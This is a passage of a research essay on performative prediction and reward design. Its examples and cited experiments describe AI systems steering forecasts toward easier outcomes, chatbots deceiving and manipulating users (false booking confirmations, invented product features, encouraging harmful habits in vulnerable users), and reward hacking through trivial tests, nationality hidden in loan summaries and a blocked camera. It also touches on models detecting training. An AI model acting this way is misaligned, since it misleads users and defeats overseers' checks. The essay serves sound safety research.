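For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but it must weight accuracy very unevenly across probabilities. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the true probability by one point, and the designer wants errors below one percentage point. Under the formula for this rule, accuracy near a probability of 2/3 must then count about 4,000 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. A system trained this way might learn very little about the range where accuracy counts less. For questions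 with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The special rule also doesn't make the forecaster neutral, because when several forecasts are self-consistent, it still favours either the highest or the lowest. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

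Statistical tests of a system's forecasts may not reveal that it is steering the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A predictor can therefore have a good track record while having a large, unwanted influence on what happens.

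### Forecasting each response separately

Some questions have no self-consistent answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19 in which every forecast is wrong. If the forecast probability of a surge in cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there is no surge. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there is a surge.

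One solution is to forecast cases separately for each possible government response, such as a surge without distancing and no surge with it. If the government's response is the only way the forecast can affect cases, and nothing else influences both the response and the cases, these forecasts stay correct whatever the forecaster says. Climate projections for different pollution scenarios have this form.

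The question now has one correct answer, but scoring can still reward a wrong one. In another of their examples, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a client takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the client to the first action and gets an expected Brier score of −0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action a probability of 0.2 sends the client to the second, whose result is easier to predict, and gets about −0.19. The client never takes the first action, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general.

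One of the two proposed solutions is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the client. This removes the reason to mislead, but it gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which a disinterested predictor is supposed to lack.

The other way is to correct the score for how unpredictable the outcome was, so that every accurate forecast has the same expected score. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.99 would then tie. Estimating the correction requires at least two outcomes for each response after the same forecast, but we can observe only one outcome for a particular bank on a particular day.

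The result also assumes that the forecaster knows how people will respond. Suppose it knows that announcing a run makes one 99% likely, but is unsure whether a reassuring forecast leads to a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. The best reassuring forecast, 0.2, then has an expected squared error of 0.01 even after the correction, while the alarming forecast has none. An uncertain forecaster would still gain by announcing the run. (This last step is not in their paper.)

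### Scoring only unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence people through its answers. In its *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores the hidden answer after the outcome occurs. When people do read an answer, the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens. It therefore earns reward only when its answer could not have influenced anybody, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. The scheme is designed to work even for a superintelligent oracle whose goal is to escape, provided that it cannot manipulate the automatic scoring. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same point in a diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's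 reward.

The drawback is that people read a forecast of what would have happened if no one had read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once the public sees a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and the company then earns 7.8. A self-consistent forecast, one that stays correct when published, would have been 10.5. Training reduced the error to zero only for unread predictions.

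For warnings, the unread answer may be more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want predictions about future risks to prevent themselves from coming true. A health ministry, for example, needs to know how bad a shortage would be if nobody acted. The paper moves the hidden answers into a simulated planning world so nobody has to discard real ones, but the forecasts then depend on how well the simulation matches reality.

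The method also has practical drawbacks. The original oracle learns only from hidden answers, which are rare by design. An automatic system must be able to check the outcome, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody gives the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle could then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

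### Asking what would happen if the answer were q

LawZero's design lets people read the answers and asks the Predictor about their effects. In the bank example, the code around the Predictor asks how probable a run would be if the published answer were q, for different values of q. The posterior gives one answer to each of these questions: 0.2 for every q below 0.5, and 0.99 for the rest. The code then looks for a value that satisfies

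q = Q(run | do(answer = q))

and finds 0.2 and 0.99. The ambiguity is in the choice of what to publish, and the training target remains unique. This clarifies the 2025 plan's demand for exactly one valid probability per question. "Will there be a run?" may have no single valid answer once the answer is public, but "Will there be a run if we publish 0.2?" does.

The do-operator matters here for the same reason as with the boxes. If earlier forecasters announced runs mainly at banks they knew to be weak, the records will show that runs usually followed announcements. Conditioning on an announcement would then partly measure those banks' weakness. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that intervening on the answer change only the Predictor's estimates about the future, not its beliefs about the past.

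It is difficult to learn the effects of answers that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. This would provide some evidence, but a depositor's reaction to a toy forecast may reveal little about a real panic.

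### Blocking the gradient

Training may simulate what happens after the system gives an answer. The training program can then raise the score in two ways, as the derivative of the expected score S shows. If f(q) is the true probability after forecast q, then

dS/dq = ∂S/∂q + ( ∂S/∂f ) f′(q)

The first term moves the forecast toward the outcome, and the second moves the outcome toward something easier to forecast. A *stop-gradient* treats the published answer as a constant, which removes the second term. In the example where 80% was the only self-consistent forecast, training with both terms leads to 90%, and training with the first alone leads to 80%.

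Ortega and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both use this device. Ortega and colleagues combine it with a training method in which the model predicts the expert's action, takes its own action, and then learns what the expert would have done. The expert must be present during training. Ortega and colleagues show that recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because the recording stops being relevant once the model does something the expert didn't do.

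Ordinary training on observed outcomes already leaves out the second term, because nobody can differentiate through the reactions of real depositors. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining of this kind and give conditions under which it settles on a *performatively stable* prediction, one that is optimal for the outcomes it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

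A stop-gradient does not help if developers select among finished systems by their realized scores. In the bank example, the second term is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so blocking it changes nothing. A system that starts at 0.3 settles on 0.2, and one that starts at 0.6 settles on 0.99. If the developers then keep the system with the better score, they choose the bank run, even though no gradient passed through an answer. They therefore also need Bengio and colleagues' rule against selecting systems by the consequences of their answers.

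### Who chooses the answer

Each procedure settles the choice between 0.2 and 0.99 differently. The table assumes that a run has probability 0.2 if nobody reads a forecast.

| Procedure | Published forecast | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the version with the best realized log score | 0.99 | Which outcome is easier to predict |
| Retrain on outcomes, or block the gradient | 0.2 or 0.99 | The first forecast |
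| Counterfactual oracle | 0.2 | What happens when nobody reads the answer |
| LawZero's Scaffold, choosing the less harmful answer | 0.2 | A rule that people wrote |

Retraining doesn't optimize the choice for anything, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as a possible safety advantage. But the depositors may lose their money because of how somebody initialized a network, without anyone having considered whether that was acceptable. With the Scaffold, the choice is deliberate. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for the choice and allow the Scaffold to prefer the answer with the lower predicted harm. An auditor can read the rule and ask the people who wrote it to justify it.

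The rule can make a large difference. In the earlier overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future. For the bank, this also gives 0.2. But if the self-consistent answers were 0.05 and 0.5, the least committal would be 0.5, which would make a run ten times as likely as 0.05 would. People who adopt a rule that ignores consequences are still responsible for the consequences of using it.

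When no answer is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to publish the one that comes closest. Neither paper applies this rule to the Covid-19 example, but the closest forecast there is exactly 50%. That doesn't exceed the government's threshold, so the surge happens and the forecast is wrong by 50 points. A forecast of 51% would be slightly less consistent but would prevent the surge. The Scaffold could publish it, but would then be issuing a false forecast for its effect. Publishing a separate forecast for each possible government response would avoid this dilemma. Withholding the forecast wouldn't solve the problem, because a government that receives no forecast may also do nothing.

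Publishing every self-consistent answer does not avoid the choice either, because depositors will also react to reading that the probability of a bank run is "20% or 99%".

### Can a disinterested predictor be accurate?

Critics of Scientist AI object that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make worse predictions. People want forecasts in order to act on them, and their actions can change the outcome, so a forecast for a world without the forecaster often doesn't apply to the actual one. Fornasiere and colleagues present this as a dilemma, in which a system that ignores its influence makes systematic errors, but one that accounts for it may have an incentive to make its answers come true.

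The objection is correct about counterfactual oracles, as the company profits show. It is weaker against LawZero's design, because the Predictor can model its influence without being rewarded for having it, like the system that predicted the effect of a warning for the health ministry. An actual run tomorrow would not improve the Predictor's training score, so training gives it no incentive to cause one.

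This reply depends on how developers handle later training. Later datasets may include the observed effects of earlier answers, which are the most direct evidence of how people respond. But unless the dataset marks those answers as the system's own outputs, the next Predictor could repeat the mistake with the boxes and take an old forecast of a bank run as evidence that the bank was weak.

People can still use honest answers to steer outcomes, as with the chess classifier. A trader could ask how a share price would respond to each possible forecast, then publish the one that would move it furthest.

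## Do experiments show that what the reward measures decides whether a model steers?

If, as argued above, indifference to consequences depends on what goes into a target and not on the target's form, then changing only what the reward measures should change whether a model steers people. Three sets of experiments come close to this comparison, but none of the researchers set out to test claims about posteriors, and only one set used the KL-penalized objective.

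### Ratings from users

Companies can train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with other language models playing the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round it talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad.

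Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who felt drawn to drugs, theft or violence. In another setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The rating measured what users believed about the booking, and the chatbot learned to change that belief.

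The most useful comparison comes from therapy-style conversations in which only some users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background profiles and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles described these users as gullible or dependent, but the result held without that hint. The other users serve as a control, because the same network, trained by the same method, did not manipulate them.

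The posterior formula shows why such a small minority is enough. The target gives each prompt its own distribution over replies, so it doesn't depend on what share of users send a given kind of prompt. As an invented example, suppose the original model encourages a harmful habit in 1% of its replies, and encouragement scores one point more than honest advice with susceptible users and one point less with everyone else. At β = 0.1, the target gives encouragement a probability of 99.6% for susceptible users and almost zero for others. If the prompts didn't indicate who was susceptible, the reward would be an average over all users, and encouragement would appear in fewer than one in a million of the target's replies.

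That calculation describes the exact optimum of expected reward minus a KL penalty. KTO also compares the model with a reference model, and Williams and colleagues set its β to 0.1, but it uses a different loss. Repeated rounds can also weaken the constraint that the reference model imposes. If each round took the previous round's model as its reference, ten exact updates at β = 0.1 would give the same target as one update at β = 0.01.

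In earlier runs, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot to imitate its best-rated conversations. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. This method is close to conditioning on a high rating, which some forum writers in the debate about RLHF preferred to reinforcement learning. It did not prevent manipulation here, because manipulative conversations were still among the best rated.

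Attempts to fix the training had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety benchmarks. The researchers also used the model GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying but began steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice. The filter removed one way to get a good rating after a failed booking, but the ratings still favoured any other way that worked.

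Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined how simulated users gave ratings, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what happens when models are trained on exploitable ratings, but not how often real people give such ratings. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

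### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through several actions that together do something its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards of later steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. The overseer gives this approval without seeing how things turn out. In the notation of the section on control, the two methods value an action as

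ordinary training: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

MONA: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

V(s′) covers everything the agent can go on to earn, by whatever means. Approval covers only the benefits that the overseer expects.

With a KL penalty, ordinary training and MONA would both have posteriors as their targets. For a calculation that is not in the paper, suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes code to pass them. It initially writes trivial tests 10% of the time. The coding step is worth 1.0 after trivial tests and 0.6 after thorough ones, and both kinds of test earn the same immediate reward. At β = 0.1, trivial tests make up 86% of ordinary training's target. They stay at 10% in MONA's target if the overseer approves of both kinds equally, and fall to 1.5% if the overseer values thorough tests 0.2 more than trivial ones. All three targets use the same prior and differ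 only in what the reward measures.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a task like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A second model graded the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered. Both training methods received the same feedback at each step, but only ordinary training let success at coding reinforce the tests that had made coding easy. The model trained this way learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned the input unchanged. It did well on its own tests but badly on hidden ones. The MONA-trained model did worse on its own tests but better on the hidden ones.

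In a second task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and this model's performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA-trained model performed almost the same after that change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

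The third task was a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released results that agents trained with ordinary PPO ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA agents never did. MONA training also corrected an agent that started out always blocking the camera, which rules out the explanation that MONA agents behave well only because they never discover the trick.

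A variation on the loan task gives the most direct evidence on whether it matters what the reward measures. Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step training, but a frozen model now read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, this time for the frozen model to pick up. Preventing the hack therefore required both one-step training and approval that was independent of the outcome.

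Leaving outcomes out of the reward can reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find an optimal policy if the overseer's foresight were perfect, but real overseers fail to recognize good strategies as well as bad ones. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, that top players thought was a blunder until they saw where it led. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary because the models of the time were too weak to do much harm. Today's models are far more capable, so that reason is now much weaker.

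Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid world with a trained one. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. An agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that trained overseers are safe.

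The MONA experiments also differ noticeably from posterior matching. The paper describes no KL penalty for its language models and omits some training details as confidential. In the grid world, the main method computes the best policy exactly, but with no prior, as if β were zero. The PPO version adds a small bonus for random behaviour, which is only loosely equivalent to a prior.

### Ratings after the outcome

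Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, seem to recommend the opposite, collecting ratings after people have seen the outcome. Their chatbot advises shoppers who can't see a product's features for themselves. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the shopper and rates the service. In one version, it gives the rating as soon as the conversation ends. In the other, it first learns whether the product it bought had the required feature.

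The researchers also measured how well the shopper really did. Buying a product without the required feature counts as −1, and buying nothing counts as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Training method and measure | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
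| PPO, true benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| DPO, satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| DPO, true benefit | −0.51 | 0.18 |

Chatbots trained on immediate ratings left shoppers almost completely satisfied, yet worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Of the three sets of experiments, this one comes closest to comparing two posteriors. Liang and colleagues used a KL penalty with PPO, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) is based on the same penalized objective. For each method, the two versions started from the same model and differed in the evidence that produced the reward. But none of the experiments with language models, including these, measured how close the trained models came to their exact targets.

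A separate study with 200 people supports the result. Participants used chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with simulated feedback. Immediately after the conversation, they rated the two kinds of chatbot about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned what they had bought, the average rating was 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.71 for the other. The share who regretted their decision was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. This is good evidence that the deception works on real people, though the training used no ratings from real people.

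Both chatbots' rewards depend on consequences. The first chatbot's reward depends on the shopper's impression at the end of the conversation. The second's depends on what the shopper buys and how that turns out, so training pushes it to steer shoppers toward purchases they will be glad of. Giving the rater more information about consequences made the chatbot more honest because lies can create a good impression but usually make the purchase turn out worse.

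The replacement was incomplete, because raters who see the outcome of one choice can't tell what they missed by not making another. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on later ratings mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have learned only that the racks were adjustable, as promised. This purchase still scores 0.81 by the researchers' measure.

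Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but prefer approval given in advance. They argue that feedback based on outcomes invites multi-step hacking, as in the loan task, and that flattery should be addressed through better oversight. Liang and colleagues partly answer this objection by taking the outcomes from a simulator that need not see the conversation, so the chatbot can't distort the simulation. But the chatbot still influences which purchase the simulator evaluates, and in the loan task that kind of influence was enough to produce multi-step hacking.

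Learning from people's reactions can also fail because the reward measures the wrong thing, without the model learning to steer anybody. In *Learning through Discernment*, a November 2026 paper, a small shopping model learned each night from another model's judgment of whether users' replies indicated success. In three of five runs, the judge on the first night mistook one to three polite farewells from disappointed users for signs of success. In those runs, the shopping model then learned almost entirely from failed attempts and never recovered. After 14 days, the five runs averaged 22.5 on a test, against 62.0 for models that learned from true outcomes.

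### Routes from output to reward

A causal influence diagram makes it easier to see what these experiments changed. It has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its objective, and arrows from causes to effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to observe or control. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrected their definition of an incentive to control, which had included kinds of control that the agent could never achieve.

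The rule that Farquhar and colleagues take from *Agent Incentives* (2021) is simple. A diagram allows an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the objective. If there is no such path, there is no such incentive. If there is one, the incentive may exist, depending on the details. The experiments fit on one small diagram:

```
             1                      2
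  output --------> rater's belief --------> reward
    |                                          ^
    |        3                      4          |
    +------------> later outcome --------------+
```

| Experiment | Change to the diagram | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, mixed users | Arrow 2 rewards harmful encouragement for some users only | Manipulated those users |
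| Farquhar and colleagues, MONA | Removes arrow 4 | Stopped multi-step hacking |
| Farquhar and colleagues, approval from outcomes | Restores arrow 4 | Resumed hacking |
| Liang and colleagues | Weakens arrow 2 and adds arrow 4 | Made fewer false claims but withheld some facts |

MONA removes the arrow that Liang and colleagues add, so the two proposals seem to conflict. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer, through arrows 1 and 2, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not solve flattery. The chatbot of Liang and colleagues can also still gain, by arranging an outcome that looks good to a rater who sees only part of it.

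The arrows in a diagram have to describe real causes. *Agent Incentives* gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only one in each pair shows the correct incentives. The fault-finder and the recommender, which had identical targets, were a similar case.

Sometimes developers want to keep one route and block another that passes through the same reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by choosing something the agent should not use, which they call the delicate state, and scoring each action as if that state had not responded to it. Let M(a) be a user's mood after reply a, and let ā be a default reply. The two ways of scoring are

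ordinary: U(a, M(a))

path-specific: U(a, M(ā))

As an invented example, suppose the score is the usefulness of the reply plus the user's mood. Flattery has usefulness 0.3 and raises mood to 1.0. Plain advice has usefulness 0.6 and leaves mood at 0.2. Ordinary scoring gives flattery 1.3 and advice 0.8. Path-specific scoring holds mood at 0.2, its value under the default reply, so flattery gets 0.5 and advice still gets 0.8. The stop-gradient in the previous section does something similar for a forecast.

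Path-specific scoring requires a causal model good enough to simulate what the user's mood would have been without the agent's influence. If flattery also makes users less likely to check facts, and the causal model omits this effect, the agent can still earn reward through it. The method also removes only the incentive to change the user's mood, so a reply chosen for its usefulness may still change it by accident.

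### Testing a disinterested predictor

LawZero's Predictor would go further than any of these methods, because the rule against training on the effects of answers would remove both arrows into the reward. The MONA results give this idea some support, since removing one of those arrows removed one kind of steering. But MONA agents still act to earn approval, and none of these experiments trained a model to match a posterior over facts.

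The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is a formal argument with no experimental section. LawZero writes that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing". Its research page describes one experiment on a related question. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, and the models could easily tell which sentence it was. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training. This matters for testing a predictor because a system that can recognize training or a test might behave differently in ordinary use.

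Researchers could adapt the bank example into a direct test. They would train a predictor on fixed records and let simulated depositors react to its answers. Then they would change how the depositors react, keep the records the same, and train again from the same starting point. If the training is disinterested, the new predictor should give the same answers as the old one. For comparison, they would repeat the procedure with predictors selected for how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. Those predictors' answers should change with the depositors' reactions. If they don't, the test is too weak to detect steering in either kind of predictor.
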